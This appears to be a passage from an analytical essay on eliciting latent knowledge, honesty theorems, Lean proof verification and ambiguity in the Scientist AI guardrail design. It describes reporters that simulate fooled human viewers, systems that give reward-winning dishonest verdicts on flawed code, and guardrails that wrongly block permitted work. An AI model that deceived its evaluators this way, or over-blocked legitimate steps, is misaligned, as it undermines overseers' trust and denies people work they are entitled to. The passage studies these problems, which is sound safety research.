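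One of the summaries shows how little such a score can prove. The word for wrong answers was trained on examples of incorrect answers. Its summary told the model to give random words or strings of characters, avoid complete sentences, and be either confused or unhelpful. The summary scored 127%, meaning that the answers it produced were rated as even more wrong than the training examples. A random string is not a correct answer, but someone who learned the word from this summary would not expect it to cover a fluent, plausible and false answer, which is the kind of wrong answer that matters most to anyone looking for the truth.

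Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to produce one-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for single-word synonyms, its list included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works for the models but makes no sense to people.

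Some synonyms may have come from the starting point of the training. The new words for flattery and for wrong answers both began with the numbers that represent "single". The model's synonyms for the flattery word included "unique" and "unmatched", and its synonyms for the wrong-answer word included "small" and "tiny". If so, the new words resemble the islanders' "bird", whose later meaning depended on how the islanders first met the aeroplane.

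Success on a task therefore shows that two readings lead to similar results on the tested cases. That may be enough for a chess player who wants to win or a user who wants shorter answers. A system that infers truth needs more, because people will use its words in new questions, including ones where the two readings give different answers.

### One answer, several or a question back?

Suppose a child was born from a donated egg. Tests show that the donor carries a certain gene and that the woman who gave birth doesn't. A doctor asks a truth-inferring system whether the child's mother carries the gene. If the system gives the two readings of "mother" equal weight and averages over them, it will answer 50%. The doctor might then order another test, even though both women have already been tested.

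It would be better to give two answers, yes if "mother" means the genetic mother and no if it means the woman who gave birth. If a program needs numbers, the system could report the probability that the answer is yes on every plausible reading and the probability that it is yes on at least one. The table shows how these two numbers separate doubt about what the word means from doubt about the facts.

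| Situation | Yes on every reading | Yes on at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Donor carries the gene, birth mother doesn't | 0% | 100% |
| One woman is the mother in both senses, and her chance of carrying the gene is 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two women, each with an independent 50% chance | 25% | 75% |

In the first case, the doctor needs to say which woman she means. In the second, she needs a test, and in the third she may need both. Averaging over the readings would give 50% in all three cases.

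Listing every reading becomes impractical when a question contains several ambiguous words. Ten words with two readings each would give 1,024 combinations, though many would lead to the same answer. When there are too many to list, the system should ask the user to refine the question, starting with the word that affects the answer most. It can skip this step if all the plausible readings give the same answer. For example, the sun has more mass than the Earth whether "mass" means rest mass or relativistic mass, so the system can answer without asking which one the user means.

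Asking users what they mean works only if they understand the choice. Newton could not have said whether he meant rest mass or relativistic mass, because he had neither concept. A system that knew about relativity would have to explain the difference to him before asking. It could first tell him that a planet's mass is constant to within a few parts in a billion under either definition, so the choice hardly matters at those speeds, and then describe what happens at higher speeds.

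None of this would help if the system had not discovered the split. A system trained on the physics of 1700 would probably have answered with great confidence that mass is the same at any speed, because it had only one reading of "mass". Conversely, an AI system could develop the better theory before people did. It would then have to teach its users the new distinction before they could ask a precise question, and, as with the grandmasters, a few correct answers from them would not show that they had understood it.

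## What happens when people can no longer check the answer?

When people can't check a system's answers, they can't tell whether it is reporting the truth or what they would have concluded themselves. The two answers are the same on questions that people judge correctly, which are the questions designers can use to train and test the system.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's machinery. Its main part is a predictor, which works out what the security camera would show if the system carried out a given plan. The system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people, with the diamond on its pedestal. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or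 tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

To predict that video, the predictor has to represent the tampering in some form. People could add a component called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would train the reporter on cases where a person can be sure of the answer, and hope it also answered correctly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues call the task of getting a system to report the information in its internal state "eliciting latent knowledge".

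At least two reporters would perform perfectly in training. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond's position and puts it into ordinary words. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond is at a point inside the vault. The human simulator instead works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

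| Case | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Clumsy theft in view of the camera | No | "No" | "No" |
| Theft hidden by a perfect fake video | No | "No" | "Yes" |

Training can include only the first two cases, because people would label the third wrongly. If the system then searched for plans that made a human simulator answer "yes", it could easily find one that fools the camera.

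The two reporters correspond to rival interpretations of the system's answers: "yes" could mean that the diamond is in the vault, or that a person who watched the video would think so. Every answer in training is equally likely under both interpretations, so more training data of this kind doesn't change their relative odds. The people are now in the position of Quine's linguist, and the system is the speaker. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty similarly, as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

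This is underdetermination rather than indeterminacy, since the diamond is either in the vault or not. Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to questions with clear answers and don't count a dispute over a borderline case as a failure.

### Better evaluators move the problem

One remedy is to train the reporter on better labels. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people who watch the video, and label each case herself. A reporter that simulated an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong. But Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could simulate a more careful viewer, who checks for every trick a person might think of. That reporter would match the operator's labels but still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody understands.

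AI assistants could teach people some of that physics, and people could then label harder cases. But the rival reporter would then simulate a person who had learned the same physics. Christiano and colleagues see no reason to expect people to learn as quickly as the predictor, even with such help. Training adjusts the predictor in whatever way improves its predictions, whether or not anyone could explain the change.

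Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which uses a pair of situations. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera to hide the theft. The two videos are identical, so a human simulator, which depends on the video, must give the same answer in both situations. Trainers could therefore reward reporters that give different answers. However, a reporter could earn this reward by responding to some other difference between the situations, so the reward alone doesn't ensure that its answers are true.

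### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the problem into theorems. They describe the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect, and the system's beliefs as its own model of those variables. For a question about the value of a variable Y, they define two properties:

- The answer y is truthful if Y really has the value y.
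- The answer y is honest if no other value is more probable according to the system's model and what it has observed.

A football referee who relies on linesmen can be honest without being truthful. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and he repeats one of their rare mistakes, his call is his best guess but still false. Another referee might have perfect linesmen but wrongly believe that someone has bribed them. When he overrules them, he is honest but mistaken, because his model of the world is wrong.

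Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a system that is capable enough and has enough information to identify the right answer. Rewarding true answers therefore seems to be a simple way to get honest ones, but the rewards have to come from an evaluator, which may be a person or some other checking process. The system earns 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 if it doesn't.

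The first theorem is about evaluators whose mistakes the system can learn to predict. Suppose an engineer grades a system's verdicts on computer code and always overlooks one kind of flaw. The system can tell that a program has the flaw and that the engineer will miss it. It would get a reward of 0 for honestly answering "incorrect" and 1 for answering "correct". Friedl and colleagues call a system "robustly capable" if it always gives the answers with the highest expected reward, so such a system will answer "correct". An earlier theorem shows that it must also have an accurate model of the code, so it doesn't believe its own answer. Every robustly capable system is therefore dishonest in this situation.

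Random mistakes do less harm. If the engineer misjudged one program in ten with no pattern, the true answer would still earn the reward nine times out of ten, so the system would still do best by answering truthfully. In practice, people's mistakes often have a pattern. Canavan and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback can make language models more convincing to people without making them more accurate.

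The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof is short:

1. Since the evaluator is always right in training, the goals "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator thinks" earn the same reward there.
2. In some situation outside training the evaluator would be wrong, and the two goals then require different answers.
3. If the training method is indifferent between systems that do equally well in training, it may produce one that follows the second goal.

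The conclusion is only that training may produce the wrong system, and it depends heavily on the method being "indifferent" between two systems, which the paper defines as meaning that, for all the method's developers know, it could produce either. The abstract makes a broader claim, that no feedback-based method can guarantee honesty if it depends only on behaviour. But a method that judges systems only by their behaviour could still tend to find simple ones, and if its developers knew it would favour the honest system, the theorem would not cover it.

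Both theorems also assume, generously, that the system's model contains the same variables as the world, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them in a shared language. Friedl and colleagues ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about something that matched nothing in the system's model. Interpretation can therefore fail even if training succeeds. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with another of the same size and quality. The honest answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" is "no" if "the diamond" means the original stone, but "yes" if any such diamond will do. A system that had learned the second meaning could honestly answer "yes" after the theft.

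### Does the theorem reach Scientist AI?

Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI, but their theorems don't carry over directly. Ward co-wrote both papers, so the two groups know each other's arguments.

The first theorem applies only when someone's judgements determine the reward. Scientist AI learns from a fixed set of records, and nobody grades its answers about truth. If an engineer wrongly writes that a program is correct, her claim is recorded as something she wrote. The system can predict that she would write this and still give "the program is correct" a low probability, so it has no incentive to adopt her mistake.

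The definition of honesty doesn't quite fit either, because it applies to a system that gives a single value, while Scientist AI reports probabilities. Statisticians have scoring rules under which a forecaster does best by reporting exactly what she believes, but using them requires knowing the true outcome, which is unavailable for the questions that matter here.

The second theorem's assumption of indifference also fails if the system approximates a Bayesian posterior. If two readings of "x is true" fit all the records equally well, the simplicity prior gives the simpler one more weight.

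If the simulator reading takes 20 bits more to describe, its probability is about one in a million. That isn't a guarantee, but it does tell us which reading the system will probably use. If the simulator reading takes 20 bits less, the system will be almost certain of the wrong reading. The underlying problem still affects Scientist AI because its anchors resemble the training cases in the second theorem. "The diamond is in the vault" and "a careful person would conclude that the diamond is in the vault" may agree on every anchor the system has.

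Bengio and colleagues reply that their design partly addresses the problem because the system has to express its reasoning in statements people can read. Each statement gets its own probability, and training penalises an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion. They accept that some of the network's internal representations might never appear in such statements, and that the problem is "not fully resolved". They add that their safety theorem doesn't need a full solution, because a dangerous predictor would have to depart from the posterior in a coordinated way that training penalises. But this argument assumes that the posterior reflects the danger, which they treat as a separate question. If the simulator reading fits the records and has the shorter description, the posterior will give it more probability, and training won't penalise it.

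### Is the honest reading the simpler one?

Christiano and colleagues begin optimistically, arguing that a direct translator could be much simpler than a human simulator. The translator needs only a rule for each concept that people ask about, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world.

However, the length of the human model is fixed, while the translation rule could get longer as the predictor becomes more sophisticated. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. The rule is fairly short if the predictor represents solid objects, longer if it represents molecules, and longer still if it represents atoms or fields. To use invented figures, if the simulator takes 1,000 bits, a translator that takes 200 bits is favoured by a factor of 2⁸⁰⁰, but one that takes 1,500 bits is disfavoured by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰. Christiano and colleagues admit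 that the room example isn't very realistic, but they think translation could already be complicated for existing networks.

Mistakes in the labels help the simulator further. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 1% of them wrong in predictable ways. The simulator reproduces all 100 mistakes, while the translator has to treat them as random noise. Encoding noise at this rate takes about 0.08 bits per label, or roughly 800 bits in total. The simulator could therefore take up to about 800 bits more to describe than the translator and still give a shorter total description of the labels.

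Scientist AI keeps people's mistakes out of its factual records, so it avoids this problem. But it must already contain a good model of people, because most of its records are about what people said. The simulator reading can refer to that model without describing it again, so the translator loses much of its apparent advantage in simplicity.

Bengio and colleagues expect the system to adopt the honest reading because a single fact can explain many remarks by different sources. This works well for a fact that also shows up in measurements. If a sensor under the pedestal registers the diamond's weight, the diamond's presence explains both the sensor's reading and the guards' reports. But suppose the records contain only the guards' reports, and a fake video has fooled all the guards. Their beliefs then predict their reports better than the diamond's location does, because people say what they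 believe. The system would have little reason to treat "the diamond is in the vault" as a claim about anything other than those beliefs. Bengio and colleagues call their expectation a premise that experiments must test, and it seems least secure for contested questions that lack measurements.

Trainers could also favour the honest reporter by penalising computing time, since a translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed about where the diamond is, while a simulator has to compute what a person would think. Christiano and colleagues found this idea more promising than penalising complexity, although it works only if the training questions are hard enough that simulation takes a lot of computation. They also considered checking the reporter's answers across many cases for suspicious patterns, but they suspect that a dishonest reporter could always look consistent, because otherwise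 consistency alone would determine the truth.

In 2021, Christiano put the chance that some method works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%. Five years later, Friedl and colleagues offered no solution. Simplicity is therefore a fair reason to expect honest answers where measurements are plentiful, but nobody has shown that it favours them elsewhere.

### From questions people can check to ones they can't

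To run experiments on this problem, researchers have to use questions whose answers they know and pretend not to know some of the answers. In easy-to-hard generalisation, they train a system on easy questions with correct labels and test it on harder ones. Canavan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bao and others in which truth probes trained on simple statements also worked on harder multiple-choice questions.

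Canavan and colleagues tested a probe on a task less like its training data. They trained it on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the probe ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it did so only 67% of the time, even though a probe trained without labels on a balanced set of commands could reach 75%.

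The probe was trained on statements about numbers, so it is encouraging that it worked at all on malicious code, and that it did better on the larger model. But two models are too few to show a trend. Even the better probe got 13% of pairs the wrong way round, and without labels for the commands, nobody could have known whether they had the better probe or the worse one.

Methods that learned from the commands themselves had a different problem. None scored above 75% when at least 99% of the training examples were safe, and in real use nearly all the available examples would be. On school maths problems, two types of probe trained without labels did significantly worse when they were given only correct solutions than when they were given a balanced mix of correct and incorrect ones. This imbalance matters for a system that learns about the world from text in which most factual statements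 are true.

Combining labelled easy questions with unlabelled hard ones sometimes helped, but it didn't reliably solve any of these problems, including the methods' overconfidence on sets that mixed maths solutions with political value judgements.

These experiments didn't include methods that retrain the whole model, which might do better, and some of the mixtures of questions were artificial. Canavan and colleagues still seem right in their main warning that if a method fails on questions nobody can check, there may be no sign of it until something goes badly wrong.

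A better test would use questions that people can't judge but that have a recorded answer. Wen and colleagues ran one such test with blog posts, and their method was better than people at telling which of two posts a man had written.

The discovery of Neptune is another case. Astronomers inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle first observed it in September 1846, about one degree from where they had calculated it would be. Researchers could similarly test an AI system by training it only on text from before a discovery and asking it about what people found later. If it did better than the experts of the time, it would be doing more than reporting their opinions. But this test can use only questions that people eventually answered.

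### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians can use software to check answers that no person could check by hand. A person or an AI system writes a mathematical statement and its proof in a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. An AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, appeared in November 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians rushed to check it with con-leche, a checker that Breitner had just created.

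The kernel is a program too, and it can have bugs. In August 2026, Lean's developers published two reports on bugs in the official kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes their response: Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check a proof with all of them. The AI system Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, along with a proof that the theorems it accepts can't contradict one another. The proof assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. The software that runs con-leche could still have a bug, so Breitner used AI to produce a second version in another programming language, where the same bug is very unlikely to occur.

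These checks leave very little doubt about whether a proof is correct. If several independent kernels accept it, nobody has to trust the system that wrote it or understand how it found the argument. A human simulator, which would write only what mathematicians would find convincing, would get no credit for a proof that was convincing but wrong.

### Does the formal statement mean what people meant?

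A checker shows that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not that this statement is the one people had in mind. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short example. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, and someone might write it as follows:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement but would reject any proof of it. Mathematicians disagree about whether 0 is a natural number, so this is much like the disagreement over "fish".

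People would discover that mistake as soon as they tried to prove the theorem. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the numbers are positive, but the statement covers only cases where c is at least a + b. Then cⁿ is always greater than aⁿ + bⁿ, because (a + b)ⁿ is, and the proof takes one line. The statement still looks a little like Fermat's Last Theorem, and every kernel would accept the proof.

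People can easily spot the extra condition in a statement this short. Fermat's Last Theorem takes a line or two to state in Lean, although Anthropic's proof, which the Xena Project's author compiled, runs to 13 million lines. Other statements, such as that of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, are much harder to read. One Lean version relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and other code beyond Lean's standard mathematics library, which human experts check.

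The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it in autumn 2026. To understand exactly what the proof establishes, a reader would need to read about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which fit none of the regular families on the list.

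The Xena Project considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition described the wrong sporadic group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. Most random mistakes would probably have this effect. But a definition broad enough to let in groups that don't belong would leave the theorem true and perhaps make it easier to prove.

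The formal statement and the English description already differ in some documented cases. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers. According to the Xena Project, 290 of the results came with Lean code, but in about 38 of these (13%) the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper's main theorem is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw the paper and the code together could easily think that Lean had checked the main result. For many of the other papers, nobody had yet systematically compared the statements, though the Xena Project's author had no reason to expect mismatches.

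After reading that post, the owners of a small website checked their own pages. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted all 26 of the site's Lean files, but that 13 statements on its pages claimed more than the files proved. This is one site's audit of itself, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere. But running more kernels can't detect this kind of error, because they all check the same formal statement, not the English description of it.

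Mathematicians have good ways to find such errors. They can trace each definition back to simpler ones, and they can test it by using it to prove things they already know. For example, if a definition is supposed to describe a group with 7,920 elements, they can ask for a proof that the group has exactly that many. Each such proof narrows what the definition could mean, so an error is unlikely to go unnoticed after several of them.

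This is much harder for a claim about the world. Someone could define "the diamond is in the vault" as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms within certain coordinates, and a program could then prove, given a model of the vault, that a plan keeps such an arrangement there. The owners would still have to decide whether a replacement stone counts, and check that the model includes everything a thief might do. Nobody has a definition of "this plan will harm someone" that a proof checker could use.

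## How much ambiguity would the Scientist AI design carry, and what would it cost?

Scientist AI is meant to work without a formal definition of harm. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that writing one is "essentially impossible" for anything that involves people and society. The designers would instead describe harm in ordinary language and rely on the system to hedge where a description could mean several things. Bengio and colleagues give no figure for how much hedging this would take, but they say what it depends on.

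Suppose a factory worker leaves a note that drum 12 is empty, and an AI agent proposes to have the drum welded. "Empty" usually means that someone has drained the fuel and washed the drum, but some workers use it for a drum that has only been drained, which may still hold explosive vapour. Assume that 0.2% of washed drums and 40% of drums that were only drained contain vapour, and that welding a drum with vapour in it injures someone half the time. The chance of an injury is then 0.1% if the worker meant "washed" and 20% if he meant "only drained".

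### What is proved and what is assumed

Bengio and colleagues call a system accurate if its probabilities approach the Bayesian posterior, it has semantic coverage, and it is rarely confident when the posterior is not. Semantic coverage means that the system does not confidently exclude the intended reading unless the data rule it out by deduction. Any remaining doubt about the meaning should show up in the system's probabilities. Taken literally, this requirement is strict, because even million-to-one odds against a reading are not a deduction. However, the definition gives no threshold for "confidently".

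The rule that the possible causes of every assertion must include its truth variable supports coverage. Programmers can enforce it by checking that the possible causes listed for the worker's note include a variable named "drum 12 is empty", but they can't check the variable's meaning that way.

Bengio and colleagues rely on semantic anchoring to fix the meaning. This is their name for the argument that a deviant meaning would fail to fit all the related evidence or need a longer description. For example, the meaning of "Drum 12 is empty" has to fit a dipstick that comes out dry, a later note that someone refilled the drum, and the same report in French. Suppose the variable actually meant "drum 12 is empty or today is Sunday". The model would then predict a dry dipstick every Sunday, even when the drum was full, and the extra rules needed to prevent this would lengthen the description.

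This is a good argument against strange meanings, but it helps much less in choosing between "washed" and "drained". Both are short and both fit the dipstick, the refill and the French report, so only evidence about vapour can distinguish them.

The paper uses "theorem" and "proposition" only for results that follow from its definitions and requirements. It labels its conclusion about accuracy a "claim".

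| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| On the questions that users ask, the system's probabilities converge to the posterior | Assumed |
| Confidence that the posterior doesn't share becomes rare with training | Proved, given that convergence |
| The best explanations of what people say typically include facts about the world | Assumed |
| The system has semantic coverage | Assumed, given enough data and computation |
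| The system is accurate | Argued from convergence and coverage |

The proved result can't replace the assumption about coverage, because it compares the system with the posterior, not with what the worker meant. For example, it counts as a failure if the system assigns a claim more than 95% probability when the posterior assigns it less than 90%. But if the posterior assigns 99% probability to the wrong sense of "empty", a system that does the same passes.

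The conditions for accuracy can conflict. If the posterior gives the worker's actual meaning a probability of one in a billion, no system can both match the posterior and give that meaning a non-negligible probability. More computation wouldn't help, because it would only bring the system closer to the posterior. The assumption of semantic coverage is therefore mostly an assumption that the prior and the data together never concentrate the posterior on a wrong reading.

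### When the speaker means something else

The system uses the same words, "drum 12 is empty", for what the worker wrote and for the fact it is trying to infer. It therefore assumes, until something shows otherwise, that the worker and the system mean the same thing by "empty".

The system can make an exception by adding the statement "this worker calls drained drums empty". Suppose that this takes 20 bits to describe, so it starts at odds of about one to a million. If someone measures one of his drums and finds vapour, the finding is 200 times likelier under the exception (40% against 0.2%), which is worth 7.6 bits. A drum without vapour counts against the exception by 0.7 bits. If the exception is true, then on average

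evidence per measured drum = 0.4 × 7.6 − 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 2.6 bits

The exception would therefore reach even odds after about eight measured drums. If nobody has measured this worker's drums, the system will be almost certain that he means "washed".

That would be far too confident, given that Marti and colleagues found at least 10 to 30 variants of meaning for common nouns. A good system could avoid the mistake by learning from all its data that about one worker in 20 uses "empty" for drained drums. Making the exception for a new worker would then take just over four bits instead of 20, so the system would start by giving "drained" a weight of 5%. It may well learn this kind of general fact about speakers from a large body of text. But to learn the frequency, it needs data on some workers whose drums somebody has measured, and for a word like "healthy" or "wrong" there may be no equivalent of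 a vapour sensor.

The definition of coverage also leaves a gap, because it protects the intended reading only of the question put to the system, not of the statements the system uses as evidence. A guardrail could interpret "Will welding drum 12 injure someone?" as its designers intend and still misread the worker's note that its answer depends on.

### A unique target does not settle the meaning

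The training objective must have exactly one minimum, at the posterior. But the posterior is unique only for a given prior and dataset, so the single minimum doesn't show that the system's statements have determinate meanings.

Suppose two teams train on the same records, which contain no evidence about vapour. In the first team's description language, "washed" is 10 bits shorter than "drained", and in the second team's it is 10 bits longer. The first team's guardrail gives "drained" a weight of about 0.1% and puts the risk of welding at 0.12%, so it would approve the welding under a 1% limit. The second team's guardrail puts the risk at almost 20% and would block it. Both teams have reached the unique minimum of their own objective, so neither will see any sign of a problem in training. No description language is neutral between every pair of readings, although Bengio and colleagues intend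 the prior to be broad and neutral.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, consider two theories that are equally consistent with all past observations. They write that the system "rests in that ambiguity and averages across both possibilities", with no drive to run an experiment that would decide between them. The absence of that drive is reassuring, but the prior sets the weights in the average, and in each team's system one reading gets almost all the weight.

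More data may not remove the ambiguity. Bengio and colleagues require the dataset to become, in the limit, as informative about the correct causal model as all observable variables together, which is close to what Quine meant by all possible evidence. Even then, causal models that agree about everything observable would keep the same odds relative to each other as they had before any data. Bengio and colleagues count people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, but an interpreter would most like to know these when deciding what someone meant.

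Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, suggested a way to ask definite questions about uncertain matters. A user can ask whether the posterior probability that an action will cause harm is between 0.90 and 0.95, instead of asking whether the action will cause harm. That question has a right answer, which a system could work out with enough computation. But the answer is right only relative to the chosen prior, and any misreading of "harm" in the posterior carries over into the answer.

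*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post by an outside critic, addresses the general plan rather than the 2026 proofs. The post argues that constructing a formal language that maps onto reality may be impossible, and that a system can't deduce the correct causal model without making causal assumptions or taking actions of its own. The first objection doesn't apply directly to a design that uses natural language, but that design faces the same difficulty in its assumption of semantic coverage.

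The second objection is partly right. A system that only reads about drums can't hold a sensor over one, but its data can include the results of other people's experiments. A commenter on the post proposes a suitable causal assumption, that the AI's language for causes should usually match people's language for similar causes. That seems sensible, but it takes for granted that the system and people mean the same things by their words.

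### Could tests catch a meaning that drifts?

After his 2025 talk, someone asked Bengio which part of the programme might be hard. He answered that the meaning of an unobserved variable might drift "into some other thing". He said he had arguments that it shouldn't but couldn't completely rule it out. He proposed checking whether the system's variables mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean.

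This comparison could catch meanings peculiar to the system. If its variable for "empty" had come to mean "labelled as empty", the two would disagree about a full drum with the wrong label. However, the language model learned from much the same text. If most people who write about empty drums never think about vapour, both systems may interpret "empty" as "drained", and their agreement would prove little. Where they disagree, someone still has to find out which is wrong. The language model may also have no interpretation of a concept that Scientist AI developed itself.

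Bengio and colleagues suggest tests with minimal pairs, questions that differ in one respect. The table gives three such tests for the drum.

| Pair of statements | Error it could catch | Error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| "Drum 12 is empty" and "A worker wrote that drum 12 is empty" | The system reports what people say instead of what is true | The same error on questions where the testers don't know that people are wrong |
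| "Drum 12 is empty" and "Le fût 12 est vide" | The meaning depends on the wording | An ambiguity that both sentences share |
| "Drum 12 is empty" and "Drum 12 contains vapour" | The system uses a weaker sense than the designers intended | A distinction that nobody thought to test |

The French pair would not reveal the problem with the drum, because "vide" is as ambiguous as "empty". The vapour pair would reveal it, because a system that treats it as certain that the drum is empty but possible that it contains vapour is using the weaker sense. But the testers would have to know that vapour matters, and anyone who knew that could have written "washed" in the instructions.

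The paper also recommends testing the system on subjects where it has seen mostly communication acts. Those tests matter most, but they are the hardest to mark because testers can be sure of few of the answers. Testers can still check whether the system's answers are consistent with one another, which would expose careless misreadings but not a misreading that is internally consistent.

### What caution costs

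Suppose the guardrail gives "washed" a weight of 0.95 and "drained" a weight of 0.05. Its estimate of the chance of an injury is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.095%

A 1% limit blocks the welding, even though the worker probably meant that the drum was safe. The unlikely reading contributes more than 90% of the estimate. The weight at which the guardrail starts to block is

(1% − 0.1%) ÷ (20% − 0.1%) ≈ 4.5%

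At a weight of 4% the estimate is 0.9%, and the welding goes ahead.

Small ambiguities add up. Suppose an instruction contains several phrases, each with a 1% chance of a hazardous meaning that would raise the risk to 20%. With one such phrase, the estimated risk is 0.3%, well under the limit. With four independent phrases it is 0.88%, and with five it is 1.08%, so the guardrail blocks the instruction even though each phrase has a 99% chance of being harmless.

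Bengio told 80,000 Hours that if a harm could be interpreted in several ways, the system's predictions would move away from 0 and 1, so it would probably reject the request. When the interviewer suggested that it might answer "I don't know" all the time, Bengio agreed that it could fail in some subjects by lacking confidence, but he preferred this to the excessive confidence of current models.

The preference is reasonable for rare, serious decisions but would hinder an agent that takes many small steps. Research on ordinary claims suggests that the choice of reading reverses the verdict for 0.1% to 3% of them. Nobody has measured the figure for instructions. If the guardrail wrongly blocked the same share of an agent's steps, independently of one another, the agent's chance of finishing a 100-step task without a wrongful block would be 90% at the 0.1% rate and 5% at the 3% rate.

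Ambiguity in the word "harm" would be worse, because it affects every action. If the guardrail gives 5% weight to a reading of "harm" that includes losing money, it would block any action with a 20% chance of costing someone money, by the same arithmetic that blocked the welding. The designers therefore have a strong reason to describe the harms they care about in detail.

The paper's guardrail blocks an output if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the logarithm of the odds of harm too much, which is a little different from a fixed 1% limit. A rise in the chance of injury from 0.1% to 1.095% multiplies the odds by 11, while a rise from 10% to 11% multiplies them by only 1.1. An unlikely hazardous reading is therefore most likely to get an output blocked where the work is normally safest.

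The safety argument also needs a limit on the total risk of a deployment, since many acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total allowance among the individual outputs. If 100 actions share a 1% allowance, each gets about 0.01%. Suppose an action carries a 0.001% risk under the ordinary reading of an instruction and a 20% risk under another. A weight of only 0.045% on the riskier reading would then trigger a block, so the guardrail would have to be more than 99.95% sure of what each instruction meant.

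If the guardrail dropped the hazardous reading, it would approve the welding every time. In 10,000 such cases, about 500 of the notes would mean "drained", and welding those drums would injure about 100 people. The other 9,500 jobs would injure about 10. Keeping the hazardous reading would block all 10,000 jobs and prevent about 110 injuries, which seems worthwhile when a vapour test takes a few minutes.

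How much harm a blocked output does depends on what happens next. When the guardrail blocks an output, the surrounding software can switch to a fallback, which could be to ask the worker whether anyone has washed the drum. The worker would then only have to answer one question. However, the published rule assumes that doing nothing is the safe choice. If the agent had proposed opening a relief valve to keep a tank from bursting, waiting for an answer could be riskier than acting. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis.

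### Are dangerous misreadings rare?

Bengio and colleagues reply that even if some meanings drift, only drift that is coordinated towards a serious harm is dangerous. They are concerned with disasters that would take many wrong safety judgements, all fitting together. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of possible networks make any one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is

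0.01^(100 × 100) = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

They say that the figures are only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. The theorem states that

chance that training produces a dangerous system ≤ R × C

Here R is the largest share of dangerous networks among untrained networks with similar training loss, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The proof is short if C is assumed to be finite. There is an argument, but not a proof, that both numbers are small. R should be small because most random errors have nothing to do with any particular disaster. C should be small because training never rewards a system for the effects of its predictions, so it does not directly favour dangerous networks.

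This argument is much weaker for errors of meaning, because they are not independent. Suppose the guardrail takes "harm to a user" to mean harm that the user complains about. Someone who has gradually become dependent on a chatbot may never complain, so this one misreading could produce all 10,000 wrong approvals. If 1% of networks had it, the share of dangerous networks would be about 1%, not 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. A shared representation makes this more likely, because the system would apply the same wrong meaning in every case.

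The paper leaves room for this objection, noting that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions in which networks vary widely with little increase in training loss. It also says that a dangerous pattern could arise from "inadequate semantic coverage". It argues that a systematic misreading would generally conflict with paraphrases, entailments and contradictions, and that training penalises such conflicts. This works for crude misreadings. But most of the harms in a body of text are there because somebody reported them, so reading "harm" as "harm that someone complains about" would fit nearly all the records.

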